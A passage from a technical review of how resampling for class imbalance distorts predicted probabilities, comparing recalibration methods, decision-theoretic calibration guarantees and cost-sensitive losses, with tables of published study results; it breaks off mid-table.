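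Oversampling and SMOTE also made forecasts too extreme. The *calibration slope* measures this by comparing differences in forecast log-odds with differences in true log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the forecasts are spread too widely. At a base rate of 2 per cent, XGBoost had a median slope of 0.84 on the original data and 0.22 after SMOTE. If two patients' forecast odds differ by a factor of 100, a slope of 0.22 implies their true odds differ by a factor of less than 3. Undersampling, by contrast, brought the slope closer to 1 for the support vector machine and the random forest.

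Random forests trained on copied examples were often well calibrated, probably because the trees grow until each leaf contains only a few patients, often all of one class. If a leaf contains only sick patients, copying one of them ten times doesn't change the leaf's forecast. Deleting healthy patients has a much larger effect, because leaves with sick patients then expand into the space the healthy ones occupied.

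This exception did not appear in real data. Carriero and colleagues predicted death within 90 days for intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, training on 976 patients and testing on 33,122. Every model that used resampling overestimated the risk, including the random forest with copied examples. Resampling raised AUROC only for the support vector machine, and a random forest trained on the original data ranked patients best.

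### Published models for real patients

*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested resampling on ten clinical data sets with a total of 605,842 patients. The team asked researchers who had published risk models to retrain those models on balanced data and change nothing else. The tasks included finding undiagnosed diabetes, forecasting low blood sugar and predicting death in intensive care.

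Resampling raised AUROC, rounded to two decimal places, in only 1 of 45 comparisons (15 models with three methods each). The median change was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores worsened by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. The results for the XGBoost model of undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4 per cent of 45,431 people, are typical.

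| Training data | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.027 | −0.20 |
| Oversampled | 0.83 | 0.162 | −3.27 |
| Undersampled | 0.83 | 0.184 | −3.42 |
| SMOTE | 0.82 | 0.043 | −1.81 |

The formula predicts an intercept of −3.2, which is close to the results for oversampling and undersampling. SMOTE made the odds about 6 times too high, whereas the formula predicts a factor of 24.

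Resampling inflates the forecast for whichever outcome is rare. The sepsis model predicted survival, the common outcome, at 93 per cent. After balancing, it greatly underestimated the chances of survival, again by about as much as the formula predicts, while its AUROC stayed at 0.70.

The only improvement in AUROC came from a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but made its Brier score seven times worse. The forest was badly calibrated even on the original data, with a calibration slope of 0.11, so avoiding resampling doesn't guarantee usable probabilities.

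One of the original models may not be a fair baseline. The logistic regression for cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 before resampling and −3.29 after oversampling. Balanced data should give roughly that intercept, which suggests that the original training already weighted the classes equally. If so, the comparison slightly understates the effect of resampling on calibration.

Similar distortions occur in models intended for suicide prevention. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a model whose developers gave people who died by suicide 124 times the weight of those who did not. In an ideal model, this weight would turn a true risk of 1 in 1,000 into a forecast of 11 per cent. The review also describes a random forest whose developers undersampled the data for each tree. It finds effects on calibration in the published results of both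 models.

### Why SMOTE seems to win

If resampling rarely improves ranking and usually damages calibration, its popularity needs explaining. Intharah and colleagues ran their own benchmark and counted how often SMOTE beat no resampling across 636 pairs of data set and learning algorithm (106 data sets and six algorithms). They measured performance with AUROC, F1, the G-mean and *PR-AUC*, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Like AUROC, PR-AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, but it drops sharply when many negatives rank near the top.

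| Measure | Pairs in which SMOTE beat no resampling |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| AUROC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

The median change in AUROC was zero, and the Brier score worsened in 470 of the 636 pairs. SMOTE therefore did well on the measures that depend on a cut-off but not on those that depend only on ranking. This would be expected if SMOTE's main effect is to push more cases over the cut-off.

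Intharah and colleagues explain this with a simple case in which a score follows a bell curve in each class, with the same spread in both. Suppose the score averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and 2 per cent of patients are sick. An accurate model of these patients gives a 50 per cent chance of disease at a score of 2.95. A model trained on balanced data gives the same forecast at a score of 1, halfway between the two averages.

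| Training data | Score at a forecast of 50% | Sick patients caught | Healthy patients cleared | Positive decisions that are right | G-mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.95 | 17% | 99.8% | 69% | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Balanced | 1.00 | 84% | 84% | 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The G-mean doubles although the model has learned nothing new about the patients. Balancing moves the cut-off to a score of 1, which in this example also gives the highest possible G-mean. Whether this is an improvement depends on the costs. With a cost ratio of 1, the balanced model would be much worse, because 90 per cent of its positive decisions are false alarms.

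A direct test supports this explanation. Intharah and colleagues trained random forests and gradient boosting without resampling and chose the cut-off on the training data. This beat SMOTE on the G-mean by a median of about 0.04 with each algorithm. Class weights performed about as well as SMOTE on all the measures they compared.

Few researchers who propose new resampling methods compare them with moving the threshold or weighting the classes. Of the 71 studies whose evaluations Intharah and colleagues examined, 41 reported the G-mean, but only three compared the new method with a moved threshold and only one with plain class weights. Of the 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 found that their own performed best. In about half of the 71, the researchers chose settings based on results from the same data they used for the final evaluation, which makes a method look better than it is.

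Some users of SMOTE make the related mistake of resampling the whole data set before dividing it into training and test data. Intharah and colleagues estimate that this happens in 37 per cent of applications. Synthetic patients in the training data may lie close to real patients in the test data, and some test patients may themselves be synthetic, so the test results are a poor guide to how the model will perform on new patients.

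A fixed cut-off can also lead researchers to reject good models. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* describes models that used a diabetes registry to predict who would spend many days in hospital the following year. Models trained on the original data had about the same AUROC as those trained on copied examples, and models trained with SMOTE variants had a lower AUROC. But the researchers dropped the models trained on the original data because they classified almost everyone as a non-case. The similar AUROC suggests that a lower cut-off would have made these models useful.

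### Where resampling can improve ranking

The largest independent comparison is more favourable to oversampling. Intharah and colleagues report that in 2019 Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 data sets. Plain SMOTE improved ranking, raising the average AUROC from 0.857 without resampling to 0.900 for support vector machines, and from 0.812 to 0.881 for decision trees. The best of the other methods added only 0.003 to 0.009 to SMOTE's AUROC, so the choice of method mattered far less than whether to oversample at all.

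Kovács used four algorithms, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network, but no strong ensemble of trees. Elor and Averbuch-Elor tested such ensembles in 2022 and concluded that balancing helps weak learners but doesn't improve predictions from strong ones. The results of Carriero and colleagues mostly fit this conclusion, since their support vector machine improved most and XGBoost got worse. Balancing may help a single decision tree because extra positives can stop pruning from reducing it to one leaf.

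Strong learners may still gain in some cases. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Zewen Liu trained random forests and gradient boosting on five public data sets with 1.9 to 70 negatives per positive. Liu measured calibration by the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed share of events across ten forecast bands of equal width, weighted by the number of cases in each band.

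| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No resampling | 0.052 | 0.111 | 0.850 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.114 | 0.867 |
| Oversampling | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.863 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.839 |
| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.113 | 0.861 |

SMOTE made calibration slightly worse, and Liu thinks the better ranking usually justifies this. That is reasonable if a user only needs a ranking. However, when Liu recalibrated the SMOTE models with Platt's scaling, their average AUROC fell to 0.848, slightly below that of the models without resampling. Part of the loss came from holding back 30 per cent of the training data for the recalibration. A user may therefore not get both reliable probabilities and better ranking from a data set of this size.

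Undersampling did by far the most damage, particularly on a yeast data set with only 34 positives among 2,417 cases. There, the ECE was 0.008 without resampling, 0.019 with SMOTE and 0.395 with undersampling. Liu attributes most of this increase to the small training set, since undersampling left only about 50 cases. Liu's evidence is that a random forest trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had an almost identical ECE of 0.397.

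This control doesn't separate the effect of the small sample from that of the artificial base rate, because a balanced random sample of about 50 cases has the same size and base rate as the undersampled data. A model that learned nothing from balanced data and gave everyone a 50 per cent chance would have an ECE of 0.486 on this data set, even if the small sample had no other effect. Liu's advice to avoid heavy undersampling when positives are very rare is still sound, because such undersampling discards nearly all the negatives and inflates the forecasts.

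### Which damage can be repaired

When resampling has only raised everyone's odds by the same factor, an engineer can correct the forecasts by dividing the odds by that factor. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the original training data to estimate a new intercept for each resampled model. Median calibration intercepts returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except where undersampling had left too few patients to fit the model. The original errors were so close to what the formula predicts that calculating the correction, rather than estimating it, would have worked nearly as well. The same is true of Andersen and colleagues' oversampled and undersampled diabetes models.

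Changing the intercept can't recover the information in discarded cases or correct forecasts that are too extreme. In the simulations by Carriero and colleagues, adjusting the intercept removed the average overestimation but left the calibration slopes unchanged. They conclude that recalibration often can't restore calibration after resampling, but their results support this only for intercept adjustments. A method that also rescales the log-odds could correct the average slope, given enough held-out data to estimate it.

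The analytic correction fails after SMOTE. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, it changed the average ECE for gradient boosting from 0.090 to 0.096, a difference that could be due to chance. On a data set of adults' incomes, it raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from forecasts to observed frequencies on held-out data, lowered the average to 0.026. Liu didn't apply the analytic correction to undersampled models, so the evidence that it works on them comes from other studies.

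Liu attributes the failure to how SMOTE changes the positives' features. After SMOTE, the analytic correction can turn an overestimate into an underestimate. In the diabetes model in Andersen and colleagues, SMOTE made the odds about 6 times too high, but the correction would divide them by 24, leaving them at about a quarter of the true odds.

Liu's SMOTE models were better calibrated after Platt scaling (ECE 0.021) than the models trained without resampling (ECE 0.052). This doesn't show that SMOTE helped, because Liu didn't recalibrate the models trained on the original data. Gradient boosting was poorly calibrated even without resampling (ECE 0.082), so recalibration may only have corrected a fault of the algorithm.

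### What remains untested

Almost all these experiments balance the classes exactly, which matches the error costs only by chance. Andersen and colleagues suggest that milder resampling might distort probabilities less. Liu tried this with SMOTE and gradient boosting, and the ECE rose steadily from 0.082 with no synthetic cases to 0.089 with full balance, so milder resampling helped only slightly in that case. None of these studies set the resampling ratio from a stated cost ratio and then compared the total cost of the decisions with the total cost from applying a cost-based threshold to a model trained without resampling. Liu lists the lack of a test with a concrete cost matrix as a limitation. Only 2 of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined measured the cost of errors.

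There is also little evidence on very rare events. The lowest base rate was 1 per cent in the simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues and 1.4 per cent in Liu's data, while fraud made up only 0.17 per cent of the card payments in Matloff's example. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues expect the same problems at lower base rates. The formula supports this for inflated forecasts, but it does not show whether resampling would help a flexible model rank cases when only a few dozen among millions are positive. Andersen and colleagues found their only gain in AUROC in their largest data set, which also had the lowest base rate.

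## How accurate the probabilities must be

A cost-based decision is correct only if the forecast leads to the same choice as the true probability would. Forecasts are never exact, but many errors don't change the decision. The expected cost a forecast error adds depends on the true probability and on which side of the decision threshold the forecast falls.

### The cost of a wrong forecast

Suppose a patient's true probability of disease is q and the model's forecast is p. If correct decisions cost nothing, treatment has an expected cost of (1 − q) · cFP and no treatment has an expected cost of q · cFN. The difference is

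(1 − q) · cFP − q · cFN = (cFP + cFN) · (c − q)

where c is the cost threshold, cFP / (cFP + cFN). If p and q lie on the same side of c, the doctor makes the right decision and the error costs nothing. If they lie on opposite sides, the extra expected cost is

(cFP + cFN) · |q − c|

*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for any cost matrix, replacing the sum with cFP − cTN + cFN − cTP. For a doctor with costs of 1 and 99, the result gives the following.

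| True probability | Forecast | Decision | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | Treat | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1.1% | Treat | 0.5 |
| 2% | 0.9% | Do not treat | 1 |
| 20% | 0.9% | Do not treat | 19 |

The forecast in the top row is wrong by 65 percentage points and does no harm, while the forecast in the third row is wrong by 1.1 points and costs as much as a needless treatment. Underestimates are also more dangerous for this doctor, because they can cost up to 99 units, while an overestimate can cost at most 1.

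When the threshold c lies between p and q, q is no farther from c than from p. A forecast error of e therefore adds at most (cFP + cFN) · e to the cost. To keep the extra cost below 0.1 units per patient, this doctor needs forecasts accurate to 0.1 percentage points, but only for patients near the threshold.

Flores and colleagues likewise argue that a model can otherwise be badly calibrated as long as the event's true probability is on the same side of c as the forecast. This must hold for each stated probability separately. The inflated forecasts from the earlier example put all 1,000 patients above 1 per cent, and 2 per cent of those patients are ill, so the condition holds on average. But 800 of them have a true risk of 0.5 per cent, and treating them costs 800 × 100 × 0.005, or 400 units, more than necessary.

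General measures of calibration include the harmless errors as well as the harmful ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pre-trained language models on 14 collections of hate speech, with 11 thresholds between 1 and 99 per cent. They used the formula to estimate how much each user would gain from recalibration, and the estimates closely matched the actual gains (r² = 0.88). The expected calibration error and three similar measures hardly predicted the gains.

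### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibrating a model requires cases that weren't used to train it. A flexible model may separate the two classes almost perfectly on its training data, which would make its scores look far more reliable than they are.

The logistic regression in *Platt scaling* turns the model's score f into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(A · f + B))

An algorithm chooses the A and B that minimize log loss on the held-out cases. Platt designed the method for support vector machines, whose scores can be any number. If the scores are instead probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, the curve can't produce forecasts below a certain value. With a B of 4 and a negative A, for example, the lowest possible forecast is 1.8 per cent, so a doctor with a threshold of 1 per cent would treat everybody.

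Using the log-odds of the score removes the floor. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* proves that the original form can still be exactly right for a model that pushes its estimates towards one half along an S-shaped curve. When the shape of the error is unknown, the paper recommends fitting a more flexible curve to the log-odds.

*Isotonic regression* requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The engineer sorts the held-out cases by score and writes down the outcomes. Wherever a higher value comes before a lower one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the sequence no longer falls anywhere. With nine cases, the result might be

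outcomes: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1

probabilities: 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ½, ½, 1, 1

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough data this adjustment is at least about as good as any other rising adjustment, whatever the user's costs. With little data, it is unreliable for the lowest and highest scores. If the 100 lowest-scoring patients each have a true risk of 2 per cent, there is a 13 per cent chance that none of them is ill. The adjustment would then give them all a forecast of 0, and a doctor who treats patients only when their forecast risk is above 1 per cent would leave them all untreated.

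*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number T, which the engineer chooses to minimise log loss on held-out data, as *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) describes. If T is 2, a forecast of 99 per cent becomes 91 per cent and a forecast of 1 per cent becomes 9 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent stays the same whatever T is. An ideal model trained with a weight of 99 gives that forecast to patients whose true risk is 1 per cent, so temperature scaling can't correct that model.

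*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found this kind of failure in models that predict which customers will leave a telephone company. Temperature scaling didn't correct tree ensembles trained with class weights. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five models tested. Platt scaling halved the calibration error of the two worst models but slightly increased the error of one that was already well calibrated.

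The best recalibration method also depends on how much data is available. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, recalibrated boosted decision trees on eight problems, using 32 to 8,192 held-out cases. Recalibration helped even with the small sets. Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases, because isotonic regression fits more of the noise. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, so it should need the least data of the three if its simple form fits.

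For rare events, the number of positives matters more than the total number of cases. At a base rate of 0.2 per cent, 2,000 cases contain about four positives. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) applied Platt scaling to each of 14 diagnoses separately. The calibration error fell from 0.140 to 0.004 for the most common diagnosis, which had 144 cases, but rose for ten of the 11 diagnoses with fewer than 50 cases.

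Extreme thresholds make it even harder to estimate probabilities accurately enough. To estimate a risk of about 1 per cent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 9,900 patients with that risk. Even a larger dataset may contain few patients whose risks are so close to the threshold.

### Patients who share a forecast

Perfect calibration doesn't guarantee the best decisions, because patients with different true risks can get the same forecast. In the graded forecasts, 800 patients have a forecast of 0.5 per cent, and 4 of them are ill. Suppose that 100 of these patients have weak immune systems and a true risk of 3 per cent, and that 1 of the other 700 is ill. The forecast is still calibrated, but the doctor should treat the 100, because that would lower the total cost for all 1,000 patients from 580 to 380.

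No adjustment of the forecast can achieve this, since it would move all 800 patients together. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that recalibrating and then applying the cost threshold gives the best decisions anyone can make from the forecast alone. They call what remains the *grouping regret*, the extra cost compared with decisions based on the true probabilities. Let m be the average true probability among cases with the same forecast and V the variance of their true probabilities. The grouping regret per case is then at most

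½ (cFP + cFN) · [√(V + (m − c)²) − |m − c|]

It can be largest when m equals c, because small differences between patients then put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also derive a lower limit. For the 800 patients here, the limits are about 5 and 228 units in total, and the true figure is 200. The researchers consider the limits informative and use the midpoint as their estimate, but the threshold in this example is extreme, and the midpoint would be only 116.

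In the hate speech experiments, isotonic regression improved decisions more than the four other recalibration methods, including two newer, more elaborate ones, and was at least ten times as fast. Further gains came only from methods that used the text again, such as retraining the last layer of the language model or training a new model on both the text and the old forecast. Training a new model with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also tried recalibrating separately within different regions of the data, which took less computing time but helped less.

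The estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in these further gains. AUROC, the Brier score and the usual calibration measures each explained a tenth or less. The estimate won't predict the gain precisely, but an organisation can use it to decide whether retraining is worth the expense.

### Forecasts for users whose costs are unknown

A weather service or software company often doesn't know what different errors cost its users. Since 2021, theorists have defined several guarantees that it could offer all its users at once, each weaker than a guarantee that its forecasts match the true probabilities.

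Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, introduced *decision calibration*. A model has this property for a set of users if each of them can correctly calculate their average loss from the forecasts alone:

average loss if outcomes followed the forecasts = average loss with the real outcomes

The equation must hold for every pairing of one user's costs with a decision rule that is best for some user in the set. Users in the set therefore know in advance what loss to expect, and none of them would do better by adopting another's rule.

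For a yes-or-no event, requiring this at every threshold amounts to ordinary calibration. When there are many possible outcomes, such as seven kinds of skin lesion, decision calibration can require less data than full calibration. Full calibration would require checking every combination of the seven probabilities, and the data needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. If each user chooses among a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows only as a polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes. The algorithm repeatedly finds the set of decisions on which the forecasts are most wrong on average, then shifts those forecasts. This search is hard to do exactly, so Zhao and colleagues use an approximation.

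They tested it on images of skin lesions with 500 randomly generated sets of costs. About five rounds of correction brought expected losses much closer to real ones, but the decisions themselves improved only slightly. The guarantee doesn't cover rules that use more than the forecast, so it wouldn't help the 100 patients with weak immune systems. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to users whose losses are a more complicated function of the outcome.

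*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) defines an *omnipredictor* relative to a family of loss functions and a class of simpler models. For every loss in the family, a fixed rule must turn the forecast into an action whose average loss is at most ε above that of the best model a user with that loss could choose from the class.

Producing probabilities that work for users with different thresholds is demanding. Suppose the chance of an event is x₁ / (x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements. A user with a threshold of one half should act when x₁ exceeds x₂, and a user with a threshold of 0.2 should act when 4x₁ exceeds x₂. These boundaries are straight lines with different slopes, so a single linear score can't produce both. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can't fix this because they don't change the direction in which the score rises.

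Gopalan and colleagues prove that *multicalibration* solves the problem for a broad range of convex losses. It requires forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. An engineer can build a multicalibrated model from any algorithm that finds rules slightly better than guessing, but the result is more complex than the models it is compared with. The guarantee doesn't extend to every classifier made by applying a threshold to one of those simpler models' scores.

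Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, cover all bounded proper losses, which include the cost-weighted error at every threshold. They show that competing on all these losses at once takes about as much data as training for one of them. Multicalibration is strictly harder. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) finds that the data needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration, when the number of groups grows as ε shrinks. For more than two outcomes, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, give an algorithm that needs about (1/ε)^(k + 1) data points for k outcomes. Cutting ε to a tenth therefore takes about 100 times as much data for ordinary calibration, 1,000 times for multicalibration, and 10,000 times for the multiclass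 algorithm with three outcomes.

| Goal | Increase in data needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 100 times |
| Omniprediction for a yes-or-no event | 100 times |
| Multicalibration with many groups | 1,000 times |
| Omniprediction with seven outcomes (Hu and colleagues' algorithm) | 100 million times |
| True probabilities that vary smoothly with ten features | 1 trillion times |

The last row follows from a classical result that Gibbs and Tibshirani cite. The same result explains why an omnipredictor is only required to do as well as a limited class of models. Even when it does, its users' decisions may still be far from the best possible.

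Many of the most data-efficient algorithms also produced randomised forecasts, so two identical patients could get different probabilities. Gibbs and Tibshirani avoid this for proper losses, and Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, do so in general with almost no extra data. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) points out that these results don't restrict the form of the model, and studies omnipredictors built from linear scores.

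*U-calibration* concerns a forecaster who issues T forecasts one after another, with no assumption about how the outcomes arise. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, define its error as

the largest value, over all bounded proper scores ℓ, of Σ ℓ(pₜ, xₜ) − Σ ℓ(β, xₜ)

where pₜ is the forecast in round t, xₜ the outcome (0 or 1) and β the share of events over all T rounds. If this error grows more slowly than T, then every user, whatever their costs, does nearly as well per round as someone who knew β in advance and always took the best single action.

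The inflated forecasts fail this test. A doctor with a cost ratio of 19 has a threshold of 5 per cent, so these forecasts lead the doctor to treat all 1,000 patients, at a cost of 980. The base rate of 2 per cent is below the threshold, and treating nobody would cost 380.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an algorithm whose error grows only as √T, whereas the worst-case error of any algorithm for ordinary calibration grows at least as fast as T to the power 0.528. *Optimal Multiclass U-Calibration Error and Beyond* (Luo and Senapati, 2024) shows that the best achievable growth for forecasts with K possible outcomes is √(KT). This slower growth is achievable partly because the guarantee is weak. A doctor who uses the forecasts is guaranteed results little better than those of treating everybody or treating nobody, whichever is better.

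It is also hard to check from a sample that a model will serve every user well. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, consider perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly between ⅓ and ⅔. Each forecast occurs only once in a finite sample, so a user with hindsight could have replaced it with what happened. Compared with that, the forecasts look bad however large the sample is. They propose that users round forecasts before acting, so that many cases share each value. But a doctor with a threshold of 1 per cent can't round to the nearest 5 per cent, and finer rounding requires more data.

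### Treating an estimate as the truth

All these guarantees assume that users treat the forecast as the true probability, which the economist Charles Manski calls *as-if optimisation*. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (Manski, 2021) studies it for doctors who choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. Manski objects that statisticians judge predictions by classical statistical theory and computer scientists by accuracy on test samples, although neither directly measures how good the resulting treatment decisions are.

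He proposes judging the whole procedure, from data to treatment, by its *maximum regret*. For each possible true probability q, the analyst averages the extra cost over all the samples the doctor might have seen. The largest of these averages is the maximum regret, and the doctor should prefer the procedure with the smallest one.

Suppose a doctor has records of 50 similar patients, and treating a healthy patient costs 1 unit while failing to treat an ill one costs 99. As-if optimisation means treating new patients if at least one of the 50 was ill, since one in 50 is 2 per cent, which is above the 1 per cent threshold, and not treating them if none was. The worst case is a true risk of about 2.9 per cent, where the records have a 22 per cent chance of containing no ill patient and the resulting mistake costs 1.9 units on average.

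| Rule | Maximum regret per patient |
|---|---|
| Treat only if at least one of the 50 was ill | 0.44 |
| Treat everybody | 1.00 |
| Treat everybody if at least one was ill, and otherwise 30% of patients at random | 0.31 |

The smoothed estimate (k + 1) / (n + 2) would also lead to treating everybody, because it never falls below 1/52. The third rule has the smallest maximum regret because it hedges between the two possible mistakes, but it requires treating identical patients differently, which many doctors would refuse to do.

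Maximum regret also leaves out what the doctor already knows. If the disease is far rarer than 2.9 per cent among similar patients elsewhere, it makes little sense to guard against a risk that high. The criterion is most useful for small groups with no such evidence. With thousands of records, as-if optimisation rarely leads to a serious mistake, provided the new patients resemble the old ones.

### When the base rate changes after deployment

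New patients often differ from those a model was built on. Suppose a hospital built the model with graded forecasts of 0.5 and 8 per cent on patients with a base rate of 2 per cent, and then uses it where the disease is rarer or more common. If sick patients look the same everywhere and so do healthy ones, 80 per cent of the sick and about 19 per cent of the healthy still get the 8 per cent forecast, but the true risks behind the two forecasts change. The table gives costs per 1,000 patients for a doctor with a threshold of 1 per cent.

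| New base rate | True risk at a forecast of 0.5% | True risk at a forecast of 8% | Best decision | Cost without adjustment | Cost after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.85% | Treat nobody | 227 | 198 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 8% | Treat those at 8% | 580 | 580 |
| 10% | 2.7% | 32% | Treat everybody | 2,149 | 900 |

A classifier trained with a weight of 99 and a threshold of one half selects the same patients as before, so it makes the same mistakes and has the costs shown in the column without adjustment.

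To correct the forecasts, the hospital multiplies their odds by the ratio of the new base rate odds to the old. If the base rate falls to 0.2 per cent, this factor is 0.098, which lowers a forecast of 8 per cent to 0.85 per cent. The threshold stays at 1 per cent.

If the hospital has access to the classifier's scores, it can correct them with the same factor. If it receives only verdicts, it can work out the new risk for each verdict and perhaps override one of them, but it can't move the cut-off to an intermediate point. To do that, it would have to retrain the classifier on the old data with a weight of 99 × 0.098, or about 9.7.

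Either repair requires the new base rate, which the hospital may not know until it has diagnosed many patients. Until then, it can roughly gauge the change from the share of patients with a forecast of 8 per cent, which is 20 per cent at the original base rate and rises to 25 per cent if the base rate is 10 per cent. But the share falls only to 18.9 per cent if the base rate drops to 0.2 per cent, and in a sample of 1,000 patients a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

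The correction can also do harm if the base rate changed for another reason. Flores and colleagues assume that the disease determines what doctors observe. In other cases, the features affect the risk of disease, as when a new clinic has older patients and age raises the risk. Suppose the new clinic's patients are split evenly between the two forecast groups, and the risks within the groups are still 0.5 and 8 per cent. The base rate is now 4.25 per cent, but the forecasts are still correct, so the correction would make them wrong.

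A hospital that adjusted its forecasts unnecessarily would raise a forecast of 0.5 per cent to about 1.1 per cent and treat everybody, at an extra cost of 250 units per 1,000 patients. To find out whether the forecasts need adjusting, the hospital needs recent diagnoses for patients in each forecast group. With enough diagnoses, it can recalibrate the model directly, without knowing why the base rate changed.

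## When training with costs helps: models that are too simple

Vapnik's principle of not solving a more general problem than necessary suggests training a model to find the boundary between the patients to treat and the rest, instead of estimating exact probabilities. The case for this is strongest when the model is misspecified, because a model that can't represent the true probabilities may still be able to represent the boundary.

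Elliott and Lieli (2010) point out in *Predicting Binary Outcomes* that knowing p is sufficient but not necessary for making the best decisions. Any function that is above the threshold exactly where p is above it leads to the same decisions, even if its values are otherwise far from p. Suppose the risk of a disease rises irregularly with age and passes the doctor's threshold of 1 per cent at 50. The doctor needs to know only that age to make the best decisions, although forecasting the risk accurately at every age would require the whole curve.

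### A boundary with the wrong slope

Finocchiaro and colleagues construct an example in which logistic regression gets the boundary wrong and no change of cut-off can repair it. There are two features, x₁ and x₂. One can think of x₁ as the reading of an instrument and x₂ as the instrument's sensitivity, which varies evenly between 0 and 1. The event occurs in half of all cases. Readings average x₂ when it occurs and −x₂ when it doesn't, and their standard deviation is x₂ in both groups. Comparing the two bell curves gives the true probability:

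p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x₁ / x₂))

The reading has to be divided by the sensitivity before it is converted to a probability. A reading of −0.5 means a probability of 27 per cent if the sensitivity is 1, and 0.7 per cent if the sensitivity is 0.2.

To find the boundary for a cost threshold c, set p equal to c and solve for x₁:

x₁ = ½ · ln(c / (1 − c)) · x₂

This is a straight line through the origin, and its slope depends on the costs. (The last line of the paper's proof drops the factor of one half.) With equal costs, c is 0.5 and the line is x₁ = 0. With a cost ratio of 9, c is 0.1 and the line is x₁ = −1.1x₂, and the user should act whenever x₁ is greater than −1.1x₂.

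Ordinary logistic regression makes the log-odds a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂. The true log-odds are a ratio, so no weights can reproduce them. Reversing the sign of every reading and swapping the outcomes leaves the population unchanged, so a positive weight on x₂ can fit no better than a negative weight of the same size, and the best weight is zero. The fitted forecast therefore depends on x₁ alone. It is the same for both readings of −0.5 above, although a user with a threshold of 10 per cent should act on only one of them. Changing the cut-off moves the vertical boundary left or right but can't tilt it.

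If a miss costs 9 units and a false alarm costs 1, the errors from the sloping line cost about 350 units per 1,000 cases. The best vertical line, at x₁ = −0.63, has a cost of about 410, and acting in every case has a cost of 500.

A *weighted hinge loss* finds the sloping line. With outcomes coded as y = 1 or −1 and a model output r between −1 and 1, the penalty is 1 − ry, multiplied by 1 − c when the event occurs and by c when it doesn't. For cases with a probability of p, the average penalty is a constant plus

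r · (c − p)

The best output is therefore 1 whenever p is above c and −1 whenever it is below, no matter how far p is from the threshold. A linear model can get arbitrarily close to these outputs by using the weighted sum x₁ + 1.1x₂ with very large coefficients.

### What the guarantee assumes

Finocchiaro and colleagues turn the example into a theorem about models trained on unlimited data. For any threshold other than one half, there is a population in which some linear model makes the best decision in every case. A linear model trained on that population with log loss, or any similar loss that treats the two outcomes alike, gets some decisions wrong whatever cut-off the user applies. The theorem doesn't show how often this problem arises.

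Their positive result covers a family of piecewise linear losses built from the cost matrix, including the weighted hinge. Training with one of these losses reaches the lowest possible cost under two main assumptions. First, some model in the chosen class must make the best decision in every case when given a suitable cut-off. Second, the class must contain models whose outputs come arbitrarily close to those decisions. Linear models can usually meet the second condition by growing their coefficients. The first is a strong condition, and an engineer can't normally check it without knowing p. If the ideal boundary is curved, a linear model doesn't meet the first condition, so the theorem doesn't apply.

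The common method of weighting the log loss doesn't have this guarantee. An ideal model's weighted output crosses one half exactly where p crosses c, but the output of a model that is too simple may not. Finocchiaro and colleagues give a small example with four groups of cases and a threshold of 0.3.

| Features (x₁, x₂) | Share of cases | True probability | Best decision | Decision after weighted log loss |
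|---|---|---|---|---|
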